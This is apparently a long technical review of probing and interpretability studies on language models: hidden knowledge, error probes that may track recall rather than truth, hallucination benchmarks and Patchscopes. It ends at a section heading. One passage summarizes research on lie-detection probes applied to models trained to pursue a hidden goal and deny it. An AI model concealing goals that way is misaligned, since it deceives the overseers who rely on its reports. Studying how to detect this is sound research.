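Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, then added the greedy answer, and the reference answer if the model had not produced it. A larger model from another family judged which answers were correct, and the researchers found in a check that its accuracy was above 99 percent.

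The probe had a higher average K than any external scorer for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent (for example, a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5), ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Asking the model to judge the answer was always the best external method, which means the models were better at recognizing correct answers than at generating them.

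On 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In some of these cases, amounting to 7.2 percent of all questions, the probe still ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one. This figure counts only reference answers that the model had less than a 1 percent chance of generating. With 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct one first once in 51 tries.

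The practical benefit was much smaller than the 40 percent gap. Greedy decoding had an average accuracy of 21.2 percent. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 percent, while choosing the answer with the highest generation probability raised it to 22.3 percent. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but using the probe improved its accuracy by only one point over greedy decoding. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's average accuracy would have been 32.0 percent. The comparison leaves out the model's own judgement of each answer, which was the strongest external scorer in the ranking experiment.

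### Could the probe supply the skill?

Both studies train a probe on answers labelled right or wrong and treat its success as evidence that the model already encodes the right answer. But the probe may have learned from the labels to use information in a way the model doesn't.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers for each town, one for how famous it is and one for how strongly the model associates it with World Heritage status. Caerleon has 3 and 1, and Blaenavon has 1 and 2. If the model's output depends on the sum, it prefers Caerleon by 4 to 3. A probe trained on many labelled answers could learn to ignore fame and would then choose Blaenavon. The association with World Heritage status was already in the model, but the probe learned to ignore fame from the labels. Whether the model "knew" the answer depends on whether knowing requires the ability to use the information.

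As their main safeguards, Orgad and colleagues tested the probe on questions outside its training data and compared it with a random pick from the same 30 responses. Gekhman and colleagues took more precautions. They removed test questions from the training data, and for questions about marriage they also made sure that nobody asked about in one set was an answer in the other. They chose relations with many possible answers, which makes guessing hard. The probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, so it probably wasn't learning facts from them.

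Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, mostly for questions that the model could answer. They say they chose this design because a probe trained on whatever the model generates, as in Orgad and colleagues' study, might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer rather than whether a given answer is correct. They did not test whether training on generated answers causes this problem.

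These precautions make it very unlikely that the probe memorized the answers to the test questions. The comparison with the external scorers is still uneven, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the output probabilities as input.

The wording of the answers may also have helped the probe. Its correct training examples were greedy answers that matched the reference answer, while the wrong ones came from sampling at temperature 2, which makes unlikely wording more common. So the probe may have learned to favour answers worded like a reference answer, and the answers the researchers added by hand had exactly that wording. This preference could not by itself rank the correct name above a wrong name written in the same style, but it might explain part of the gap.

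### Facts the model never learned

If the probe supplied most of the skill, it should also work on facts that the model never learned. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LUMOS* with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Without examples in the prompt, their linear probes scored between 71 and 83 percent on questions drawn from the training data, and between 51 and 64 percent on questions about later events. The models' training seems to matter a great deal. But the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the models had seen the facts. They came from different sources, and Ye and colleagues kept only those later questions that all three sizes of the model had failed on every attempt.

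*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) includes a control that keeps the questions the same. Its method presents a question with several answers and reads from the hidden states which one the model recognizes as correct. Across eight models, the method's balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for items the models did not know and 0.25 for guessing. After unlearning, a procedure meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, recognition fell to the level of unknown items. This is good evidence that such a method depends on what the model has learned, although it doesn't rule out that other probes benefit from their labels.

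### How much do the outputs already reveal?

How much hidden knowledge researchers find, if any, also depends on how carefully they read the model's output. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90 percent, and the two probes' predictions diverged. They count a fact as known when the first probe predicts the correct option, so their result depends on the same inference from a probe's success to the model's knowledge.

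In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case where the output probabilities contained most of the information that seemed hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO", which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.89. This difference was always positive, which is why the model never answered "NO", but it was generally larger for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold for answering "YES" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUCs were 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the logits.

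A badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every answer's score does not change how the answers rank. The two groups do agree that a model's output probabilities can reveal more than the answer it writes. Gekhman and colleagues closed much of the gap for Llama by asking the model to judge an answer.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves. A classifier that saw only ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, matched or beat the hidden-state probes. With strict labels and a 4-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. They say such experiments cannot establish that a model encodes more than its output shows. That claim is too strong for short factual answers, because their models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy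 to spot from the text, whereas "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" are equally complete answers. The result is still a good reason to include a text-only baseline.

Such a baseline would also help show whether the hidden states contain privileged information, meaning information about the model that its input text alone does not give. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a study in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes built for a single model. This suggests that much of what a correctness probe detects may be common to many models, such as which questions are hard. That explanation works less well when a probe ranks different answers to the same question, though the probe could still learn which kinds of answer tend to be right.

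### Recovering answers without a probe

Researchers can avoid the problem of a trained probe by changing how the model answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used the behaviour of 13 models to separate facts the models had not encoded from facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. When the models were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts in the second group.

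*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of an answer they had failed to produce. With this cue, the models corrected about 60 percent of the failures that they could also correct by reasoning, but only 27 to 34 percent of the others. The agreement between two different methods suggests that models store some answers they fail to give. Neither method measures exactly how many, because some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. The first token narrows down the possible answers, and the reasoning test required only one correct answer in 16 attempts.

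## Cheang et al. ask whether error probes track truth or recall

A probe that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones may be detecting recall rather than truth. Models tend to be right about things they learned in training, and they often guess about things they didn't. The probe could therefore do well even if it cannot tell whether a recalled answer is true.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that error probes mostly track recall rather than truth. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. Because of this association, a model may answer "Chicago" both for "Barack Obama studied in the city of", which they count as correct, and for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which is wrong. If one association produces both answers, the hidden states behind them may look alike.

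A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still write that she was born in Portland. That guess hardly depends on her name, so the hidden states that produce it should be easier to tell apart from those that produce a recalled answer.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues start from Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall facts. In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the hidden states of the subject's tokens. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then pick out the requested attribute.

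Cheang et al. tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 queries built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each query was a prompt for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The Obama example is therefore only an illustration. In this dataset, an associated error might be naming a famous person's brother as their father.

The researchers ran each query a second time while preventing attention from reading the subject's tokens. They then compared the model's two probability distributions for the next token, P without the block and Q with it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far each distribution is from their average M:

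M = (P + Q) / 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂(P(t) / M(t)) + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂(Q(t) / M(t))

The sums run over all tokens t. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the block changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. Their probabilities in M are then 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.15.

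A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers. Otherwise it counts as an unassociated hallucination.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

By this rule, about one in six of Llama's errors is associated.

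### Associated errors are hard to detect

Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type and tested it on 200 of each. They also tried several scores that need no access to hidden states. The table gives the AUCs for Llama. The last row comes from a separate test with 200 queries per group.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
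|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last subject token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The most informative row is page views, which detect unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states do, even though they don't measure anything the model computed. So a probe could come close to 0.93 just by detecting whether the subject is well known. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also interprets signals of this kind as a measure of how familiar a name is to the model.

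The hidden states fit the hypothesis. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token states was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Cheang et al. propose that information about a particular subject makes the states less similar, and that without it they mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. They also computed a silhouette score, which is near 1 for two well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 for correct answers and unassociated errors, but 0.002 for correct answers and associated errors.

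Associated errors occur mostly with well-known people. Among the least viewed subjects, 5 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 1 percent were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. Among the most viewed, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Cheang et al. warn that associated errors may be common in practice if people mostly ask about popular subjects. Even among the most viewed subjects, though, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

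Cheang et al. also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it had answered wrongly while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions that had led to such errors. But it also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, about the same as the 28 percent it refused among questions that had led to associated errors. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33 percent.

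### Does the grouping rule decide the result?

The rule selects wrong answers that depend heavily on attention to the subject, and correct answers tend to depend on it too, so it is not surprising that the two groups have similar attention flow. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that they also corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens and those of the last token, one layer at a time. Both interventions had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues call this independent validation.

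The evidence from the extra interventions is less independent than Cheang et al. suggest. Information about the subject reaches the last token mainly through attention, so corrupting the subject's hidden states should have much the same effect as blocking attention to them. Corrupting the last token's state is a somewhat better test. But if blocking attention changes the output a lot, that state must normally contain a lot of information from the subject, so corrupting it should change the output too. The extra interventions do show that the grouping doesn't depend on a single measurement, but not that a correct answer and an associated error are alike in every respect that a probe could use.

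The rule also favours confident errors. In the two-token example, when the block makes the tokens equally likely, the divergence is 0.15 if the model starts at 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.007 if it starts at 0.6 and 0.4. Associated errors will therefore tend to be answers to which the model gave a high probability, so the probability score was unlikely to detect them.

The cut-off makes this worse because every associated error has a divergence above the average for correct answers, while correct answers fall on both sides of that average. A detector that measured only dependence on the subject would tend to rate an associated error as safer than a typical correct answer. Matching each wrong answer with a correct one that has the same divergence would be fairer.

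The trained probes are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the rule does not determine how well they do. If the hidden states contained a strong signal of truth separate from recall, a probe trained on 2,000 labelled answers should have found much of it, even among errors selected this way. The best probe for Llama reached only 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.66 to 0.72.

That result is still clearly better than guessing, and other probes might do better. This probe used the final token's state in the last layer, but Orgad and colleagues had found that error probes work best at the exact answer tokens, mostly in middle or later layers.

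Some evidence comes from grouping questions without using attention. When Orgad and colleagues sorted questions by sampling 30 answers to each, their probes were among the least accurate at recognizing questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a similar limit for confidence-based detectors, since a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer with high probability. If the probes track recall, that would also help explain why Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred among datasets of factual questions but usually had little advantage over the logits on other kinds of task.

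Recall probably accounts for a large part of what error probes detect, but the evidence on hidden knowledge makes it unlikely to account for all of it. In Gekhman and colleagues' question about the Volvo B58, the model's preference for "BMW" looks very much like an associated error, but their probe ranked the correct answers above it. Recognizing a familiar subject would not be enough to produce that ranking.

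### Information from the question and from the answer

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines where an error probe's information comes from. The study covered 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, with 2,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions per dataset.

Their main experiment also blocked attention, but they measured the effect on the probe's verdict, whereas Cheang and colleagues had measured the effect on the model's output. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the important question tokens are "South Carolina" and "capital". They prevented all later tokens from attending to these and ran the probe again. They called an example question-anchored if the verdict switched between correct and wrong, and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

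In the question-anchored group, the probe's estimated probability changed a lot, while in the answer-anchored group it hardly moved. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a verdict cannot flip unless the probability crosses the threshold. A verdict that was close to the threshold to begin with also flips more easily. Luo and colleagues therefore ran several further tests:

- Blocking random question tokens had much less effect than blocking the important ones, in both groups.
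- For questions the model had answered correctly, they replaced the subject with one from another question, which should make the answer wrong. The probe's verdict flipped much more often in the question-anchored group.
- They removed the question altogether and gave the model only its own answer. The probe's output changed substantially in the question-anchored group and stayed about the same in the answer-anchored group.

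The last two tests also remove or change the question, so they are similar to the test that defined the groups, but they make it unlikely that the grouping is merely a side effect of blocking attention. The answer-only test is more useful because it shows that, for many examples, the probe gives the same prediction without any information from the question. In those cases, the probe may be detecting how the answer is worded or how typical it is. Training a classifier on the text of the answer could test this.

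Question-anchored examples had higher answer accuracy and involved more popular subjects than answer-anchored examples. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that information flows strongly from well-known subjects, but it doesn't show that the flow indicates truth. According to Cheang and colleagues, an associated error also has a strong flow from the subject, so a probe that relies on the question might accept it. Testing this would require applying both groupings to the same answers.

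Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which group an example belonged to. For three of the models, its AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, depending on the model and dataset. They interpret this as "intrinsic awareness" of the two pathways, which seems too strong because the groups also differ in how popular their subjects are, and a probe could use that difference.

The distinction did help with detection. One of their methods trains a separate error probe for each group and combines the two:

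p = π · p_Q + (1 − π) · p_A

Here p_Q and p_A are the two probes' estimated probabilities that the answer is wrong, and π is the estimated probability that the example is question-anchored. Their other method strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question before the probe reads the hidden state. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3-8B.

| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
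|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| One probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two combined probes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Probe with adjusted attention | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Two unspecialized probes reached an AUC of only 0.89 on PopQA, so combining probes was not enough to produce the gain. When specialized probes were combined with random weights, the AUC fell to 0.76. The adjusted-attention method is harder to interpret because it also trains extra parameters inside the attention layers, which could explain its improvement.

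### How much comes from the benchmark?

A probe can also score well because of how researchers built the test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other models.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. The other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain freely written responses that people or an automatic judge labelled afterwards. As a control that uses no hidden states, they measured how similar the hallucinated answer's wording is to the reference answer's. The table compares this control's AUC on Llama-3.3-70B with those of two linear probes. SAPLMA (2023) reads the last token's state at one layer, and DRIFT, which they introduce, reads how the average state changes between four upper layers.

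| Dataset | Answers in the prompt? | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

They conclude that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from how benchmarks are built. Their best evidence is a second run on HaluEval in which the model wrote its own answers and DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. But that run also replaced ready-made errors with the model's own, which may be harder to detect for other reasons, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

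The text control is weaker evidence. It requires the reference answer, which a real detector would not have, and a high score shows only that a shortcut exists. On the Legal dataset, the control scored 0.89 while both probes were near chance, so those probes evidently did not use the shortcut. A classifier given the model's prompt and answer but not its hidden states would be a better control.

The paper's figures also need caution because some conflict. According to the text, the control is at chance on the two datasets without answers in the prompt, but the results table gives it 0.77 on HaluBench. The text also puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the same table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. An appendix gives DRIFT an AUC of 0.89 on MedHallu, compared with 0.55 in the main results.

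Two findings still matter for error probes. On HaluBench, the two supervised probes had an average AUC of about 0.88 across 12 models, so probes can work on data where the prompt does not contain the answers. Both probes failed on RAGTruth, where an error is a statement that the supplied passages don't support. Such a statement can be true, so a signal of recall or truth might be of little use for finding these errors. The expert labels also came with the published dataset, so the probed models were probably reading other models' responses. Lee and colleagues found that a direction learned from responses a model reads can fail on responses it writes.

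The shortcut that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe cannot explain the results of Orgad et al. or Cheang et al., because both teams labelled answers that the models had written themselves. Recall is still the most plausible explanation for the difference between associated and unassociated errors.

### False statements and statements a model believes false

The statement "Obama was born in Chicago" is false, but a model may believe it. A model that has learned the wrong city makes an honest mistake when it writes "Chicago". If a model would normally answer "Honolulu" but writes "Chicago" under pressure from the user, its hidden states could reveal the conflict. Of these two cases, a probe for statements that a model believes to be false should flag only the second. It should also flag a true statement if the model believes it to be false.

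In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested such probes in cases where the text alone does not show what the model believes. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contain a false statement, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They then applied the probes to three new situations. First, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and used a hint to make it change its answer. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models in that family, their most flexible probe almost always recognized the changed answers. Second, they asked Chinese models politically sensitive questions, and the AUC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. This test used another language model to label answers as false, and assumed that the models had learned that those answers were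 false. Third, they used eight versions of a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They tested whether the probe could separate these denials from honest denials of goals the model did not have, and it reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.997 for five of the eight. A simpler score, the difference in log-probability between admitting and denying a lie when asked, did about as well on the hidden goals (median AUC 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe) and on the changed answers from Qwen3.5-9B and larger models.

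These results are good evidence that hidden states can reflect more than whether a model is recalling a fact. They don't contradict Cheang and colleagues' results, because a model that gives an associated answer may well believe it. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs.

Some associated errors may fall between a lie and an honest mistake. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between a correct candidate and a distractor, and asked two separate questions about the facts needed to decide. In 61 percent of the wrong choices by one version of Claude, the model had answered both questions correctly, so it had the relevant facts but failed to use them.

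*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes looking for such cases by rephrasing the question and checking whether the model then answers correctly. Doing this for Cheang and colleagues' 1,406 associated errors would separate those where the model can produce the right answer from those where it repeats the wrong one. A probe should do better on the first group if hidden states represent truth as the model has learned it, but equally badly on both if error probes detect only recall.

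## Patchscopes reads a hidden state through a second prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues designed Patchscopes to work without the labelled examples a probe needs and to give fuller answers than the single tokens the logit lens produces. They copy a hidden state into a second prompt, worded so that a sensible continuation has to draw on that state. They call each specific combination of prompt, position, layer and other settings a Patchscope.

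### One run from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-J's hidden state for "United States" is enough to find the country's largest city. The run has four steps:

1. Run GPT-J on a text that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state at "States" after, say, layer 8. "States" is the last token of the name, so its state can include information from "United".
2. Run GPT-J on the target prompt "The largest city in x". At a chosen layer, say layer 5, replace the state at "x" with the saved one.
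3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and let the model write up to 20 tokens.
4. Check whether "New York City" appears in them.

The target prompt doesn't mention the United States, and the model has no access to the source text during the second run, so any information about which country is meant has to come from the saved state. However, New York City is also a plausible output without that information, so one success is weak evidence. The experiment needs many subjects with different answers.

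The two prompts in Patchscopes have almost nothing in common, because the purpose is to separate the hidden state from its original context. In an ordinary patching experiment, the prompts should differ in only one respect.

### The general form and its special cases

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the state they want to read with four symbols, (S, i, M, l). S is the source prompt, i the position of the token, M the model and l the layer. Five more, (T, i*, f, M*, l*), specify where the state goes. T is the target prompt, i* a position in it, M* the model that processes it and l* one of that model's layers. The function f can change the vector on the way. With h for the states of the source run and h* for those of the target run, the patch is the replacement

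h*(i*, l*) ← f(h(i, l))

The target model then computes everything after layer l* from the changed state. In the example, M and M* are both GPT-J, l is 8, l* is 5, i* is the position of "x", and f is the identity function, which leaves the vector unchanged. If M and M* are different models, f may have to change the vector's length.

Several older methods are settings of the same scheme. In all the rows below, the source and target models are the same.

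| Method | Target prompt T | Function f | Target layer l* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Makes no difference | Identity | Last |
| Tuned lens | Makes no difference | Linear map plus a constant | Last |
| Future Lens | A fixed or a learned prompt | Linear map | Same as source |
| Causal tracing | The source prompt with added noise | Identity | Same as source |
| Next-token Patchscope | A pattern of repeated tokens | Identity | Same as source |
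| Attribute Patchscope | A relation followed by "x" | Identity | Any |

The target prompt does not affect the two lenses because only the output matrix comes after the last layer, and it works on one position at a time. Future Lens and causal tracing also fit the scheme. Future Lens, a 2023 method by Pal and colleagues, tries to predict several upcoming tokens from a single state, and one of its target prompts is "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". Causal tracing is the noise-based patching used in the GPT-2 XL study that Zhang and Nanda re-examined. Experiments that switch off part of a model fit too, with an f that always returns zeros. Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not count probing as a special case.

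According to the Patchscopes paper, the notation is not a contribution in itself but is useful because it connects methods that seem unrelated and exposes combinations nobody has tried. For example, most earlier work had used the same model and the same prompt for both the source and the target.

Patchscopes and causal tracing share notation but have different purposes. In causal tracing, the model answers the original question, so a restored answer is evidence about how it normally answers that question. When GPT-J completes "The largest city in x" in Patchscopes, it answers a question that may not have come up in the source text.

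### Predicting the next token from a middle layer

In their first experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to predict a model's next token from the hidden states of earlier layers. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia (12 billion), and LLaMA2 and Vicuna (13 billion each).

Patchscopes used a target prompt of the form "tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂; …; tokₖ", with randomly chosen tokens. This pattern should encourage the model to repeat whatever is at the last position. Patchscopes took the hidden state at the end of a source text and inserted it at the last position of the target prompt, in the layer it came from.

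They compared the result with the model's real prediction on 2,000 texts. Precision@1 is the share of texts for which the estimate and the real prediction have the same top token. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the model's real output gives to the estimate's top token. If the real output gives "Rome" a probability of 0.5 and "Paris" 0.4, and the estimate ranks "Paris" first, the estimate is simply wrong under Precision@1. Its surprisal is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, which is not much worse than the 0.69 it would have had with "Rome" first.

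From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope did better than both lenses on all four models. Its largest gain was 98 percent, in layers 18 to 22. Every method did badly in the first 10 layers, where the Patchscope was about as good as the logit lens and the tuned lens was slightly better than either. Five sets of random tokens gave similar results on LLaMA2. A prompt with only padding before the last token did worse overall, so the repeated pattern seems to help.

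The lenses applied less computation to the hidden state than the Patchscope did. LLaMA2 has 40 layers, so a state from layer 20 passes through 20 more layers in the Patchscope and through none in the logit lens. Those 20 layers also produce the model's real prediction, and they process the state much as they would have in the source run, except that they can no longer attend to the source text. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of how much the remaining layers still depend on that text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that in most cases they don't, and that fairly early states already carry the information for the prediction. This doesn't mean that the model has finished computing the next token by then.

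The tuned lens in this comparison was also probably weaker than the original. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted it to the final hidden state instead of the final prediction, using linear regression on 10,000 examples. A hidden state in LLaMA2 13B has 5,120 entries, so the regression had to fit 5,121 numbers for each output entry. Under textbook assumptions, fitting that many numbers to 10,000 examples gives roughly twice the squared error on new data that unlimited examples would give. A better-trained lens might have narrowed the gap.

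### Extracting attributes of a subject

The second experiment used prompts like "The largest city in x" and compared the Patchscope with a linear probe. The data came from Hernandez and colleagues' collection of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "largest city" and "New York City". Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J could complete correctly within 20 tokens. For each fact, they used five short Wikipedia passages that contained the subject as source prompts, whether or not the passages were about the relation.

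The researchers trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer on the hidden state at the subject's last token. Each probe chose among the objects in its training data. The researchers used three-fold cross-validation: they trained on two thirds of the examples and tested on the remaining third, holding out a different third each time. The Patchscope needed no training, and they tried it with every combination of source and target layer.

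The main results cover 12 tasks with 1,453 data points. The table gives accuracy averaged over all source layers.

| Task | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% | Patchscope |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% | Patchscope |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1% | 48.1% | Patchscope |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% | Patchscope |
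| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% | Patchscope |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% | Patchscope |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 18.4% | Neither |
| Inside colour of a fruit | 37.4% | 38.0% | Neither |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9% | 63.2% | Neither |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% | Neither |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 72.2% | Neither |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% | Probe |

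The Patchscope was significantly better than the probe on six tasks and significantly worse on one. (An appendix gives slightly different figures for object categories, 68.9 and 55.7 percent, but the same method scores higher.) The Patchscope consistently beat the probe in early source layers and did at least as well in middle ones. It did worse almost only in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states have shifted towards predicting the next token of the source text, which makes other facts about the subject harder to extract.

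### Does the comparison favour the Patchscope?

The two methods were scored differently. For each source layer, the probe counted as correct only if its most probable object was the right one. The Patchscope counted as correct if the right object appeared anywhere in a 20-token continuation for at least one target layer, which gave it 28 attempts per source layer, one for each layer of GPT-J.

If 28 independent attempts each had a 5 percent chance of containing the answer by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76 percent. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar continuations, so the real chance must be lower. But luck could still matter for tasks with few possible answers. For example, a continuation that listed "solid, liquid or gas" would count as correct for every substance.

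Luck probably doesn't explain the result on company CEOs, since a model is unlikely to guess the right name by chance, even in 28 attempts. The probe was at a bigger disadvantage on this task because it could only give answers from its training data. Few companies share a CEO, so if a company was missing from that data, its CEO usually was too, and the probe couldn't get the answer right.

The probe scored 0 on seven tasks that were left out of the main table. One of them was naming a country's largest city, on which the Patchscope scored 67.8 percent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the probe's failure to a lack of training examples, but examples from other countries would not have helped much. The probe can only choose among answers that appear in its training data, and facts about France and Japan would not add "New York City" to them. Leaving these tasks out was fair to the probe,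 but a milder form of the same problem affects the tasks in the table that have many possible answers.

The probe was also short of training data. Six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 data points, so the probe trained on at most 26 in each round of cross-validation for those tasks. A GPT-J hidden state has 4,096 entries, which meant fitting thousands of weights for each possible answer from those few examples.

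These problems affect different rows of the table. Food origins, tools, currencies and CEOs have many possible answers, so the Patchscope's large leads there are largely due to the probe's limited list of answers. Substances and fruit colours have few possible answers, which makes the probe a stronger competitor, but the Patchscope's extra attempts could matter more. The experiment shows that Patchscopes have a practical advantage, because they can give an answer that nobody has put on a list. But the differences in the table are an unreliable measure of how much more information a Patchscope extracts from the same state.

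In their significance tests, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the two methods' accuracies layer by layer and treated each layer as a separate observation. But the layers' accuracies are far from independent, because each layer only adds an update to the state from the layer below, and all layers were tested on the same facts. The very small p-values (below 0.00001 for the six wins) show that the difference was consistent across layers, but not how well it would hold for a new set of companies or fruits. Testing that would require treating the subjects as the observations.

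A later study gives some idea of how much the choice of layer matters. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated six of the factual tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the any-layer rule and an average over source layers 1 to 15, Patchscopes had accuracies between 0.21 and 0.73. When they inserted only the layer-15 state, and only into the first layer, the accuracies were between 0.04 and 0.22. On the sport that an athlete plays, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.22. This comparison changes the source layer as well as the number of attempts, so the scoring rule can't take all the blame, and another single target layer might have done better. It still suggests that someone who has to commit to one pair of layers in advance should expect much lower accuracy. (Li and colleagues mainly ask whether such answers reveal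 anything that the input text alone does not.)

It would be fairer to choose the target layer using one set of subjects, measure accuracy on another, and count only the first answer in each continuation.

### What a successful readout means

According to Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a success shows that information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". The phrase "via the post-patching computation" matters because the later layers may add information that the patched representation did not contain.

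In the largest-city example, the state at "States" might already contain "New York City". It might also contain only the identity of the country, in which case the later layers look up the city as they would for the written prompt "The largest city in the United States". The output is the same either way. The second possibility would explain why the Patchscope did so well in early layers, where a state may identify its subject without yet containing many facts about it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that success in an early layer does not mean that the state encodes the attribute explicitly.

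A linear probe doesn't use the model's later layers. It can learn from its labels, as in the debate over hidden knowledge, but it can't retrieve a fact about a company that was not in its training data. So even a fair comparison would not show which method better measures what a state contains, because the probe tests whether a weighted sum can pick out the attribute, while the Patchscope tests whether the rest of the model can produce it.

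### SelfIE asks the model to summarize a vector

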